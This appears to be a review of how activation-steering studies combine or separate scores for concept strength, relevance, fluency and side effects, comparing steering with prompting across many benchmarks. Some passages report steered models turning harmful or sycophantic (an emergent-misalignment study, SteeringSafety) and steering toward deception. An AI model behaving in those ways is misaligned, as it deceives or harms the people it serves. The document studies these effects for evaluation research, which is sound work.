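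Later steering papers kept the measure. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) omits a separate fluency score on the grounds that nonsense already scores poorly on informativeness. On Llama-3-8B, its method A-LQR raised the product by about 17% while keeping informativeness above 96%. ActAdd, a simpler method that adds a fixed vector, raised the product by 13% but made the answers noticeably less informative. Because the two products are similar, this difference is visible only when informativeness is also reported separately.

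Xenos and colleagues also report the product, and on this benchmark their steering method outscores prompting by 80.3 to 58.7 on Llama-3.1-8B and by 92.2 to 71.9 on Gemma-2-9B. On AxBench, prompting was ahead for both models. The two benchmarks use different tasks and judges as well as different formulas, so the reversal isn't evidence that the product favours steering. Prompting also left Gemma with a lower product than no intervention, which scored 79.5. The product doesn't show whether the prompt made Gemma less truthful or more evasive, and the two problems would need different remedies.

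### Behaviour times coherence

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) applied the same idea to concepts shortly before AxBench appeared. Its method, SAE-Targeted Steering, first learns how different steering vectors change the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the model's output. It then builds a vector predicted to increase one chosen feature with few side effects.

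Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B towards nine topics and moods, including London, weddings and anger. For each one, the model wrote 256 short continuations of "I think", and GPT-4o-mini rated them from 1 to 10 for behaviour (whether the text discusses a wedding, for example) and for coherence. The model had no instruction to follow, so there was no relevance score. They averaged each rating across the texts, rescaled the averages to 0–1, and multiplied them. Because they averaged before multiplying, the on-topic texts need not be the coherent ones.

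With each method at its best strength, SAE-Targeted Steering averaged 0.36 over the nine tasks, compared with 0.22 for a difference-of-means vector and 0.13 for ordinary steering with sparse autoencoder features. It scored highest on seven tasks. Its largest win was on London, where it scored 0.54 and the other two methods scored 0.05 and 0.01. Without London, its average lead over the difference-of-means vector falls from 0.14 to 0.10. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, the three methods averaged 0.34, 0.25 and 0.22, in the same order.

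These numbers look low partly because the unsteered model, which had no training as a chatbot, scored only 0.64 for coherence. A method that put every text fully on topic without affecting coherence would therefore score 0.64, and the 0.54 for weddings is close to that.

The rescaling also matters more for a product than for a plain average. The unsteered model scored 0 for behaviour, which implies that the lowest rating, 1, became 0. Dividing the ratings by ten instead would have given the model 0.1 for behaviour and a combined score of about 0.07, even though its text had nothing to do with the topic. If a judge's scores are all too low by the same proportion, the products keep the same ranking, but a scale that starts at the wrong point can change it.

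Under SAE-Targeted Steering, coherence rose to about 0.71 before it fell. Chalnev and colleagues traced the rise to a correction term in their vectors. They suspect the judge may simply have scored text higher for the extra proper nouns that this term produced. A rise from 0.64 to 0.71 adds 11% to the product at any level of behaviour, so a quirk of the coherence judge could explain a small lead, but not one as large as the lead on London.

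### Generation success divided by perplexity

A ratio can do the work of a product when one of the measures is better when it is lower. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, needed a way to choose the steering strength for thousands of sparse autoencoder features without asking a judge. They measured the concept by generation success, the average number of times a text contains any of the 20 tokens most closely tied to the feature. For fluency, they used perplexity, which is high when another language model finds the text improbable. They chose the strength with the highest value of

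generation success / perplexity.

Dividing by perplexity is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal, so this ratio is a product of two criteria. Doubling the number of concept words offsets a doubling of perplexity. Arad and colleagues also divided each measure by its maximum over all the data to scale it to between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the chosen steering strength, because it multiplies every ratio by the same constant.

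The ratio can give repetitive text a high score, a problem that a judge's fluency score largely avoids. One of Arad and colleagues' features promotes words for hair, and at high strength the model wrote "hair" over and over. Such a text contains many concept words, and its perplexity may be low because repetition is easy to predict. Krishna and colleagues had already objected to perplexity as a measure of fluency, partly because unnatural sentences made of common words tend to score well. Arad and colleagues dealt with the problem by first discarding any strength with a generation success above 3, a limit they chose from early experiments. The ratio also has no rule that sets the score to zero when a text isn't fluent. Perplexity is finite in practice, so gibberish with some concept words always keeps a positive score.

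They used the ratio only to choose steering strengths. To compare their features with other steering methods, they used AxBench's harmonic mean. Features that passed their test of influence on the output scored 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with the 0.191 Stanford NLP had reported for sparse autoencoders.

### The minimum

The minimum rule is

m = min(*c*, *r*, *f*).

The minimum scores an output by its worst aspect. This suits cases where one quality can't make up for another: a reader who can't follow a garbled answer gains nothing from its relevance. The minimum also assumes less about the ratings. It requires only that a 1 for fluency be about as bad as a 1 for relevance, whereas the product and the harmonic mean treat a 1 as exactly half as good as a 2, which AxBench's descriptions of the levels don't establish.

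Even so, steering researchers seldom seem to use the minimum to rank methods. Xenos and colleagues come closest, but they take the minimum of only fluency and relevance, the two measures of text quality, and plot the concept score against it.

One likely reason is that the rule discards so much information. All seven kinds of partial failure on AxBench's scale get the same 0.5, whether one criterion fell short or all three did. An output can therefore beat another on two criteria, match it on the third, and still get the same combined score. Only improvements to the lowest score count, so a method that fixed every fluency error would gain nothing on answers where the concept score was lower.

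In Li and colleagues' table of TruthfulQA results, truthfulness is lower than the implied informativeness for every method, so the minimum of the two is just the truthfulness score. Fine-tuning, steering and prompting would again score nearly the same, and the scores would not reflect the loss of information that the product was meant to detect. The minimum would penalize a model that answered "No comment" to every question, but not one that only gave that answer more often.

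The choice between a product and a minimum could reverse a result. Li and colleagues steered both whole attention heads and individual coordinates spread across the heads. Steering the scattered coordinates raised truthfulness to 55.3%, compared with 45.1% for whole heads, but implied informativeness was only 71%, compared with 94%. Whole heads score higher under the product (42.3 to 39.2), while the scattered coordinates score higher under the minimum (55.3 to 45.1), which does not reflect their 23-point loss in informativeness.

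The minimum also depends heavily on how strict each judge is. If the fluency judge is harsher than the others, fluency will usually be the lowest score, and the ranking will become a ranking by fluency. The same problem affects the choice of steering strength. When the rule is applied to average scores, the minimum peaks roughly where the rising concept curve crosses the lower of the falling fluency and relevance curves. At the strength Louapre chose, concept was still the lowest of the three averages. The minimum would keep rising with stronger steering for as long as concept remained the lowest, however fast fluency and relevance were falling. A stricter fluency judge would move the crossing point to a lower strength, even if the model's outputs were identical.

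## Success rates and quality thresholds

People who plan to use a steered model need to know how often its outputs will be usable, which a success rate measures. The researcher sets a minimum score for each criterion, such as 1 for fluency, and calculates the share of outputs that meet every minimum. An average of combined scores doesn't show how often that happens. On AxBench, an average harmonic mean of 1.0 could come from a model that writes perfect answers half the time and useless ones the other half, or from one whose every answer scores 1 on all three criteria.

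Researchers use quality thresholds in at least four ways, and the resulting numbers are easy to confuse. Many papers that use them replace the separate fluency and relevance scores with a single coherence rating, usually from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint success rate | Count the outputs that pass every bar and divide by all outputs | How often does a request get a usable answer? |
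| Conditional success rate | Drop the incoherent outputs, then take the share of the rest that show the concept | How often does the concept appear when the text is sound? |
| Quality gate | Drop every steering strength whose text quality is below the bar, then take the best remaining concept score | How strongly can a method express the concept at acceptable quality? |
| Matched quality | Adjust each method's strength until all have the same text quality, then compare concept scores | Which method gets more of the concept for the same damage? |

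### Joint and conditional success rates

Suppose a steered model writes 100 outputs, of which 40 are coherent, and 30 of those 40 show the concept. The joint success rate is 30/100, or 30%. The conditional rate is 30/40, or 75%. The two are linked by

joint rate = share of coherent outputs × conditional rate,

which here is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. The conditional rate therefore leaves out the damage that steering does to the text, and this can change a ranking. If another method writes 90 coherent outputs and 45 of them show the concept, its conditional rate is only 50%, but its joint rate is 45%. Most users would be better off with the second method. The conditional rate matters more to someone who can filter out incoherent text automatically and try again. With the first method, that person would need 2.5 attempts on average for each coherent output, and three quarters of the outputs they kept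 would show the concept.

The gap between the two rates can be just as large in practice. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors derived from a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, make a model harmful on unrelated requests. They counted the responses that one judge rated harmful and that scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence, then divided by the total number of prompts. This is a joint success rate, where a "success" is a harmful answer. The table shows the results at three steering strengths on a test with 313 prompts.

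| Steering strength | Coherent responses | Coherent and harmful | Joint rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 12.8% | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The joint rate peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and then fell to zero. By then the model had mostly stopped writing coherent text, so Cao and colleagues warn against reading the fall as a recovery of safe behaviour. In a control experiment with a vector derived from secure code, the joint rate was also zero, but all 313 responses were coherent. The share of coherent outputs distinguishes the two cases, so it should accompany any joint rate.

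Conditional rates are also less precise because they are based on fewer outputs. At a strength of 3, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points for the joint rate and about 12 for the conditional rate. At a strength of 5, the conditional rate is based on four outputs, so it is almost meaningless.

Even two joint rates from the same paper may not be comparable. Cao and colleagues treat any harmfulness score above zero as harmful on this test, but require the maximum score of 5 on their other benchmark.

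Like the zero rule, a simple pass or fail hides why an output failed. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, avoid this with three labels. An output is a success if it answers the prompt coherently and includes the concept. It is under-steered if the concept is missing, and over-steered if it doesn't address the prompt coherently. They had a language model label 1.4 million outputs, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three small models. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600 outputs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

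As steering strength rose, the under-steered share fell steadily and the over-steered share grew, while the success rate rose and then declined. An experimenter can therefore use the labels to decide whether to try a higher or lower strength. Fan and colleagues also excluded every prompt-concept pair for which the unsteered model already succeeded, so the success rate includes only successes that steering produced.

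Overall success rates were low, between 11% and 23% depending on the model and method. These rates appear to cover all the strengths tested, including many that were too weak or too strong, so they understate what each method can do at its best strength. They also depend on the choice of strengths. Fan and colleagues tested 45 strengths for a difference-of-means vector and 18 for a vector from a linear classifier, and adding a few extreme strengths to either list would have lowered that method's rate.

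### Quality gates

A joint success rate applies the threshold to each output, whereas a quality gate applies it to a whole setting. A gate that required 80% of outputs to be coherent would reject the first method in the example above at that strength, even though it produced 30 usable outputs. The experimenter would then have to use a strength that damaged the text less.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) steered a small Qwen model to acknowledge what a user had shared instead of offering feedback on it. The model did so on 65% of 60 prompts without steering, 82% at a strength of 0.5, and 98% at a strength of 1. The paper excluded a strength of 1.5 because it broke the text. Checking coherence matters here because gibberish doesn't offer feedback either, so a broken model could otherwise appear to succeed every time. The paper's check requires a minimum length and enough distinct tokens,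 which catches very short or repetitive text but would miss fluent nonsense.

### FaithSteer-BENCH's three gates

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, replace the combined score with a set of pass-or-fail verdicts. They choose one strength for each method on separate calibration data, keep it fixed, and apply three gates:

- **Control.** The average probability of the target answer must be at least 0.70 and must have risen by at least 0.15. Accuracy on the target behaviour must have risen by at least 5 percentage points, and the effect must not vary much between inputs.
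- **Capability.** Accuracy on four general benchmarks may fall by no more than 2 points on average.
- **Stress.** When the researchers change the conditions, the probability of the target answer must stay at 80% or more of its original level. The changes include giving the model a role, translating the questions into Chinese and encoding them in Base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The worst result decides the verdict.

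All the tests are multiple choice, so the benchmark doesn't measure fluency. It also doesn't compare steering with prompting. The full set of verdicts covers one behaviour, refusal, and two steering methods, CAA and ITI, on four models. CAA uses the difference of averages described earlier, and this version of ITI takes its vector from a linear classifier.

| Model | Method | Probability of target answer, before → after steering | Change in general accuracy (points) | Worst share kept under stress | Gates passed |
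|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | CAA | 0.65 → 0.77 | +1.5 | 0.66 | Capability |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ITI | 0.65 → 0.77 | −11.25 | 0.66 | None |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | CAA | 0.67 → 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.64 | Capability |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | ITI | 0.67 → 0.75 | −6.0 | 0.65 | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAA | 0.62 → 0.66 | −1.75 | 0.76 | Capability |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ITI | 0.62 → 0.65 | −7.25 | 0.75 | None |
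| Gemma-7B | CAA | 0.42 → 0.58 | +0.25 | 0.83 | Capability, stress |
| Gemma-7B | ITI | 0.42 → 0.64 | −5.25 | 0.72 | None |

No combination passed the control gate. Ding and colleagues conclude that gains in control often overstate how reliable steering would be in practice. The capability results support this most clearly, because CAA and ITI gave similar control on three of the models but ITI reduced general accuracy far more. But they chose each strength to maximize control, so a weaker ITI setting might have passed the capability gate. They acknowledge that testing one strength doesn't capture the full trade-off.

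To pass the control gate, a model must reach a probability of 0.70 and also gain at least 0.15. A model that starts at 0.65 therefore has to reach 0.80, which is why both methods failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat at 0.77. ITI on Gemma-7B gained 0.22, more than any other combination of method and model, but failed because it ended at 0.64.

The stress gate has a more serious problem. Under Base64, the probability of the target answer was between 0.46 and 0.51 for every combination, about what guessing between two options would give. The models may have been unable to read the encoded questions, in which case the result is weak evidence about steering. The gate also requires a method to keep at least 80% of its original probability under stress. If the stressed probability is 0.5, the original can be at most 0.625. The control gate requires at least 0.70, so no method can pass both gates when Base64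 reduces the model to guessing.

CAA on Gemma-7B was the only method and model pairing to pass the stress gate, with a probability of 0.48 under Base64. CAA on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed with a slightly higher probability of 0.51. Gemma-7B passed because CAA started with less control over it, so there was less control to lose under stress.

### Comparison at matched quality

A quality threshold gives no credit for quality above it, so two methods can pass with text of very different quality. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check, Heyman and Vandeputte left the steering strength at 1 and reported accuracy and coherence separately. Accuracy alone would have hidden a large difference between two versions of A-PSR on Gemma-2-9B, which followed 71.9% and 71.3% of the formatting instructions but had coherence scores of 82.3 and 95.1.

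The comparison in *What Can We Actually Steer?* has the same problem to a greater degree, because the steered text was far less coherent than the prompted text. Weakening the steering until the two were equally coherent would probably have weakened the personality traits too.

For personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte therefore compare methods at the same coherence. They steered three models to be evil, to flatter the user (sycophancy) or to make things up (hallucination). Judges scored how strongly each response showed the trait and how coherent it was. For each method, the procedure is as follows:

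1. Choose a target coherence, which is either 80 out of 100 or the average coherence of the prompted responses.
2. Start with a range of strengths from 0 to 10 and test the midpoint, 5, by sampling ten responses to each of 20 questions and averaging their coherence.
3. If coherence is above the target, the model can tolerate more steering, so keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise, keep the lower half.
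4. Repeat with the new midpoint until the range is narrower than 0.01 or a set number of steps is reached.
5. Take the two tested results with coherence just above and just below the target, and interpolate between their trait scores.

For example, if one steering strength gives a coherence of 82 and a trait score of 60, and a slightly higher strength gives 78 and 70, the interpolated trait score at a coherence of 80 is 65.

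The table shows average scores for the three traits. The first number in each cell is the score at a coherence of 80, and the second is the score at the coherence that prompting reaches. S-PSR is the single-layer version of A-PSR. The constant vectors were also trained to imitate prompting, but they apply the same strength at every token.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
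| Prompting | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |
| DiffMean, one layer | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 79.3 / 57.4 | 89.0 / 50.1 | 71.6 / 48.8 |
| S-PSR, one layer | 91.1 / 66.8 | 98.8 / 74.7 | 83.3 / 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, every layer | 98.9 / 95.8 | 98.9 / 91.3 | 96.1 / 83.6 |
| A-PSR, every layer | 98.6 / 92.5 | 99.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 83.9 |

At the same level of coherence as prompting, A-PSR beat prompting on all three models, though by only about one point on the two Llama models. Constant vectors at every layer beat prompting on two models, and none of the single-layer methods beat it on any.

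At equal coherence, S-PSR scores lower than prompting by 21 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 11 on Qwen. At a coherence of 80, it scores higher by 3 and 12 points, but its text is less coherent than prompting's. Prompting's coherence was evidently above 80, because matching it weakened the trait for every steering method. The second number in each cell is therefore the one to use for comparing steering with prompting.

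Matching also has limits. The search relies on coherence falling as strength rises, but in Chalnev and colleagues' experiment, coherence rose at first. Methods with equal average coherence can also damage answers in different ways, since an average of 80 could mean that every answer rambles a little or that a fifth are gibberish. And matching equalises only what the judge measures. Heyman and Vandeputte's coherence judge could give a completely incorrect answer full marks, so two methods with equal coherence might differ in accuracy.

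Researchers can also match methods on the target behaviour and compare how well they preserve the model's other abilities. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, did this for a method that steers only a short span, sometimes a single token, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this method often preserved more general capability than steering throughout the response, at a comparable level of control. Its trade-off between control and capability was competitive with prompting and in some settings better. This comparison suits a user who needs a fixed level of the behaviour, such as a required output format, and wants to know how much general capability the model will lose.

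### The cliff at the bar

With any threshold, a tiny difference in score can change the verdict. On FaithSteer-BENCH's hallucination task, CAA raised Gemma-7B's probability of the target answer from 0.66 to 0.80. That gain of 0.14 fell just short of the required 0.15, though CAA met the other three control requirements. A threshold also ignores differences between scores on the same side of it. With Cao and colleagues' cut-off, a rambling answer that scores 51 for coherence counts as much as a lucid one that scores 100.

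The choice of coherence threshold can change which method scores higher. On Qwen, DiffMean scores 74.8 at a coherence of 80, against 71.6 for the single-layer constant vector. At the higher coherence that prompting reaches, DiffMean scores 34.8 and the constant vector 48.8. Two methods can also score similarly at one threshold and very differently at another. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a second version of S-PSR to make prompted responses more likely, without requiring it to reproduce the prompt's activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, this version scored 96.8 at a coherence of 80, only 2 points below the version in the table. At prompting's coherence, it scored 45.0, almost 30 points below.

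AxBench scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, so if every criterion has the same threshold, the only useful choices are 1 and 2. That choice can change which method ranks higher. Suppose one method scores 2 on every criterion for half its outputs and 0 on at least one criterion for the rest. Another scores 1, 2 and 2 on 80% of its outputs and has a 0 in the others. The second method has the higher success rate at a threshold of 1 (80% to 50%), but the first does at a threshold of 2 (50% to 0%).

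Which outputs pass a threshold also depends on the judge. Xenos and colleagues found that people rated fluency 0.33 points higher than their LLM judge did on AxBench's 0–2 scale. The judge gave 175 of 296 outputs a 1, so a threshold of 2 would have rejected them all, including some that people would have passed.

The usual reply is that researchers can report results across a range of bars. For a joint success rate, this takes no new outputs or ratings, only a recount. It also shows how success rates relate to the minimum rule. An output passes a bar on every criterion exactly when its lowest score passes, so on AxBench's scale

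average minimum = joint rate at a bar of 1 + joint rate at a bar of 2.

In the example above, the first method's average minimum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the second's is 0.8 + 0 = 0.8. Unlike the average minimum, the two success rates together show whether a method produces a few excellent outputs or many passable ones. With ratings from 0 to 100, the average minimum likewise equals the area under a curve that plots the joint rate against the bar.

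Quality gates and matched comparisons take more work to repeat, because a different threshold may require outputs at strengths that the researchers haven't tested. An easier option is to show the rejected settings too. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) does this in its plots of how well a steered model produces seven types of question. Lines connect the settings with a fluency and format score above 4.0, and the settings below that threshold appear as separate points. Readers who would accept rougher text can see how much more of the target behaviour they would get.

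## The case for reporting the scores separately

No single combined score can suit everyone, because the right trade-off between concept, relevance and fluency depends on what a steered model is for. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) makes the same argument about leaderboards for language software, and calls for them to publish separate statistics so that users can re-rank the models by their own needs.

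A user's tolerance for damage can decide whether steering is worth using. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj looked for the strength with the largest effect that kept the loss of accuracy on each of three general benchmarks within a set limit, then tested the chosen strength on fresh data.

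| Accuracy loss allowed | Combinations where some steering qualified | Effect and accuracy both confirmed on fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Part of the jump between 1 and 3 points may come from Raj's cautious requirement that the lower end of a 95% confidence interval stay within the budget. Still, the table shows the result at each tolerance. A combined score builds in one tolerance, and a reader who has only that score can't work out the result for another.

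A combined score can also favour the method that does worse on the criterion a user cares about most. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen with any weighted average that gives every criterion some weight. With three equal weights, a system that scores 1, 1 and 0 averages 0.67 and beats one that scores 0.6 on every criterion. The zero rule prevents this result but not milder cases. If the first system scored 0.4 instead of 0, its harmonic mean would be 0.67, which still beats 0.6. The paper therefore accepts combined scores for ranking systems that already meet every essential requirement, but not for deciding whether they meet them.

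### Different failures with the same score

A fall in the combined score can have opposite causes. Yang and colleagues chose a strength for each method on English prompts, then tested the steered models in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, the gain in combined score over the unsteered model shrank by 43% for HyperSteer and by 57% for FLAS. HyperSteer expressed the concept as strongly as in English, but its losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled. FLAS lost over half of its concept gain, and its relevance loss shrank slightly, though its fluency also got worse. A lower strength might help HyperSteer in other languages but would probably make FLAS worse. Someone who saw only the combined scores couldn't tell which method needed which change.

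### Harms outside the three scores

The side effects that the three scores miss can be large. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then looked for changes in other behaviour across 18 datasets. Models that refused less often became more sycophantic, and their scores on a test of commonsense morality fell by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted models' political views by as much as 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another. Reasoning ability hardly changed. A sycophantic answer can be fluent, relevant and full of the target concept, so AxBench's three judges could give it full marks.

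Siu and colleagues report two separate numbers for each method. Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5. Entanglement, their term for unintended changes in other behaviour, is

√(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²),

taken over all the tests that steering was not meant to affect. Squaring the changes stops gains on some tests from cancelling losses on others. It also means that an improvement counts as heavily as a loss, which makes sense for political views but less so for morality.

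These harms are a reason to measure more things, not to report the scores separately. A paper that reported concept, relevance and fluency side by side would miss the sycophancy too. Even a longer list of measures can still miss harms. When Raj's interventions were limited to a 3-point loss on the three protected benchmarks, they still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 10 points on average, although Raj used only 64 of these problems and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations.

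### SteerScope's eleven side effects

SteerScope, the evaluation suite that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, covers many of the harms that AxBench leaves out. It compares 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B: 19 kinds of activation steering, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. For each method and strength, it plots the concept score against a composite of eleven side effects.

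| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Text | Fluency; relevance |
| Abilities | Language understanding (SuperGLUE); knowledge (MMLU); mathematics (MATH); following checkable instructions (IFEval) |
| Truthfulness | Choosing true statements over common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
| Social bias | Bias when the context leaves the answer open; bias when the context settles it (both BBQ) |
| Safety | Unsafe answers to harmful requests; refusals of harmless requests (both JailbreakBench) |

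For a measure where higher is better, the damage is

*d* = (unsteered score − steered score) / length of the scale.

The subtraction is reversed for measures where lower is better, such as bias. The composite is the unweighted average of the eleven values of *d*, so a composite of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by an average of a tenth of their scales.

A-PSR, the method that imitates a steering prompt at every layer, beats prompting on AxBench's combined score. In the English part of the language test, it raised that score by 0.95 on the smaller model and 1.18 on the larger one, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for prompting. At the strengths Yang and colleagues chose for the main comparison, it raised the concept score by 1.20 and 1.30 points out of 2, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. But no steering method, at any strength, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting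 on either model without also having worse composite side effects.

A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but does more damage, so neither method is better on both counts. A user who needs a very strong concept might reasonably choose A-PSR, and Yang and colleagues see access to these stronger settings as a remaining advantage of steering. A-PSR's lead on the combined score also depends on having enough training data. In a test with 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, it gained less than prompting on both models.

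SteerScope also still needs a combining rule. Its composite is a plain average of eleven measures, so an improvement on one can cancel damage on another, and each has a weight of only one eleventh. If every output went from perfectly fluent to gibberish and the other measures stayed the same, the composite would rise by only 0.09, less than A-PSR's total. Yang and colleagues also used AxBench's harmonic mean to choose the strengths for the A-PSR figures above. The finding about prompting doesn't depend on that choice, because it covers every strength they tested.

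### The reweighting test

To check whether the finding about prompting depends on equal weights, Yang and colleagues replaced them with random ones. They drew a million sets of eleven weights from each of three distributions, with each set adding up to 1, and recomputed the composite for every method and strength. They counted prompting as undominated in a draw if no rival had both a higher concept score and a lower composite than prompting.

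The distributions belong to the Dirichlet family, a standard way of generating random proportions. Its parameter controls how evenly the weight is spread.

| How the weights fall | Dirichlet parameter | Prompting undominated, 2B | Prompting undominated, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 5 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Uniform (every set of weights equally likely) | 1 | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly on a few measures | 0.2 | 88.61% | 92.07% |

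Prompting's undominated position therefore doesn't depend on equal weighting. But when most of the weight fell on a few side effects (last row), some rival beat prompting on both concept and damage in about 11% of draws on the smaller model and 8% on the larger. A user who cares mainly about those side effects could find that rival only if the eleven measures were available separately. The rankings on individual measures also differ. In particular, the ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

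But being undominated is a weak requirement. The test varies the weights of the side effects relative to one another but assigns no value to the concept itself, so it can't establish that prompting is the best choice. A method that barely changed the model could also pass, since few rivals would do less damage.

First place can be much less stable. *BenchScope* (2026) applied random weights to a composite of six general benchmarks. With uniformly drawn weights, the top model changed 38% of the time, and 23 different models reached first place. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st out of 4,576 on mathematics.

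### Two studies that keep the scores apart

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also listed as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. They built each steering vector from 200 contrasting examples, and a judge rated trait, coherence and relevance separately from 0 to 100. The table shows average trait scores for four of their five categories.

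| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. A single score would have made this pattern harder to see, because steering also left coherence and relevance at little more than half their levels under prompting.

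However, those levels are averages over all trials. The experiments included strengths up to 20, where coherence and relevance fell close to zero. If the averages include these settings, as seems likely, they overstate the damage at the moderate strengths where traits were strongest. Separate scores can mislead like this when they come from different outputs.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Mind the Performance Gap* by taking all their measurements from the same responses. They tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a plain-language request into changes to several sparse autoencoder features. Two Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice MMLU questions, reasoning step by step, while steered towards each of 14 styles, such as humorous or concise. A judge rated the responses for behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated accuracy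 from the multiple-choice answers.

| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B | Auto Steer with prompting | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B | No steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
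| 70B | Auto Steer with prompting | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested style than prompting on both models, but accuracy fell by 20 points on the smaller model and 13 on the larger. The drop varied greatly by style. On the 8B model, accuracy was 60.8% when steering towards a concise style but only 24.7%, about the level of guessing, when steering towards an educational one. Coherence was a poor substitute for accuracy because the correlation between them was only about 0.3, and even the most coherent responses were wrong 10% to 30% of the time.

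Sprejer and colleagues used only the vendor's recommended strength. A weaker setting might have kept much of the style with smaller side effects, so their results apply to the tool as supplied and not to steering in general.

### Choosing between undominated methods

Separate scores are enough to rank two methods when one scores higher on all three. On the 8B model, for example, adding a prompt to Auto Steer improved all three scores. Stanford NLP also plotted concept against relevance as steering strength varied, and ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score of the steering methods at every level of relevance. ReFT-r1 therefore ranks first among them on those two criteria, though the comparison leaves out fluency.

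Where no method dominates, someone who has to pick one must still weigh the scores somehow. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) similarly says that choosing the most trustworthy model from a set requires reducing many scores to one. The need for a single score is greater when choosing steering strengths. AxBench's 14 strengths and 500 concepts give 7,000 sets of scores for a single method at a single layer, which is too many to weigh by hand.

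Readers who are given no rule for combining the scores will apply their own, perhaps without noticing. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting has the best overall balance, but they don't define balance. Their conclusion is easy to accept for the 8B model, but for the 70B model it depends on the rule. With all three averages rescaled to run from 0 to 1, prompting has the higher harmonic mean (0.74 versus 0.70), but Auto Steer has the higher minimum (0.64 versus 0.53). Two readers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same table. A published formula would at least let them see where they disagree.

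Researchers who measure side effects separately often still combine them with effectiveness in one score. Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement, their measure of side effects. This ratio can make a weak method look excellent if its side effects are very small. On bias, one method gets a ratio above 7 on two models, even though no bias intervention closed as much as 20% of the gap to a perfect score. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) subtracts instead. A judge compares steered and unsteered answers, and the net effect is the share of comparisons in which the intended value became more prominent minus the corresponding share for other values. A method with shares of 90% and 70% gets the same net effect as one with 60% and 40%, although the first changes the model far more.

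The same dispute exists over measures of national wellbeing, where a United Nations expert group recently proposed a dashboard of indicators without an overall index. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of combining such indicators, using invented data for ten countries. Most gave similar rankings. The differences mainly affected countries with unbalanced profiles, and arose when a method derived its weights from the data. Steered models often have unbalanced profiles, with a strong concept but damaged text, so readers who combine the scores by their own rules are especially likely to disagree about these models.

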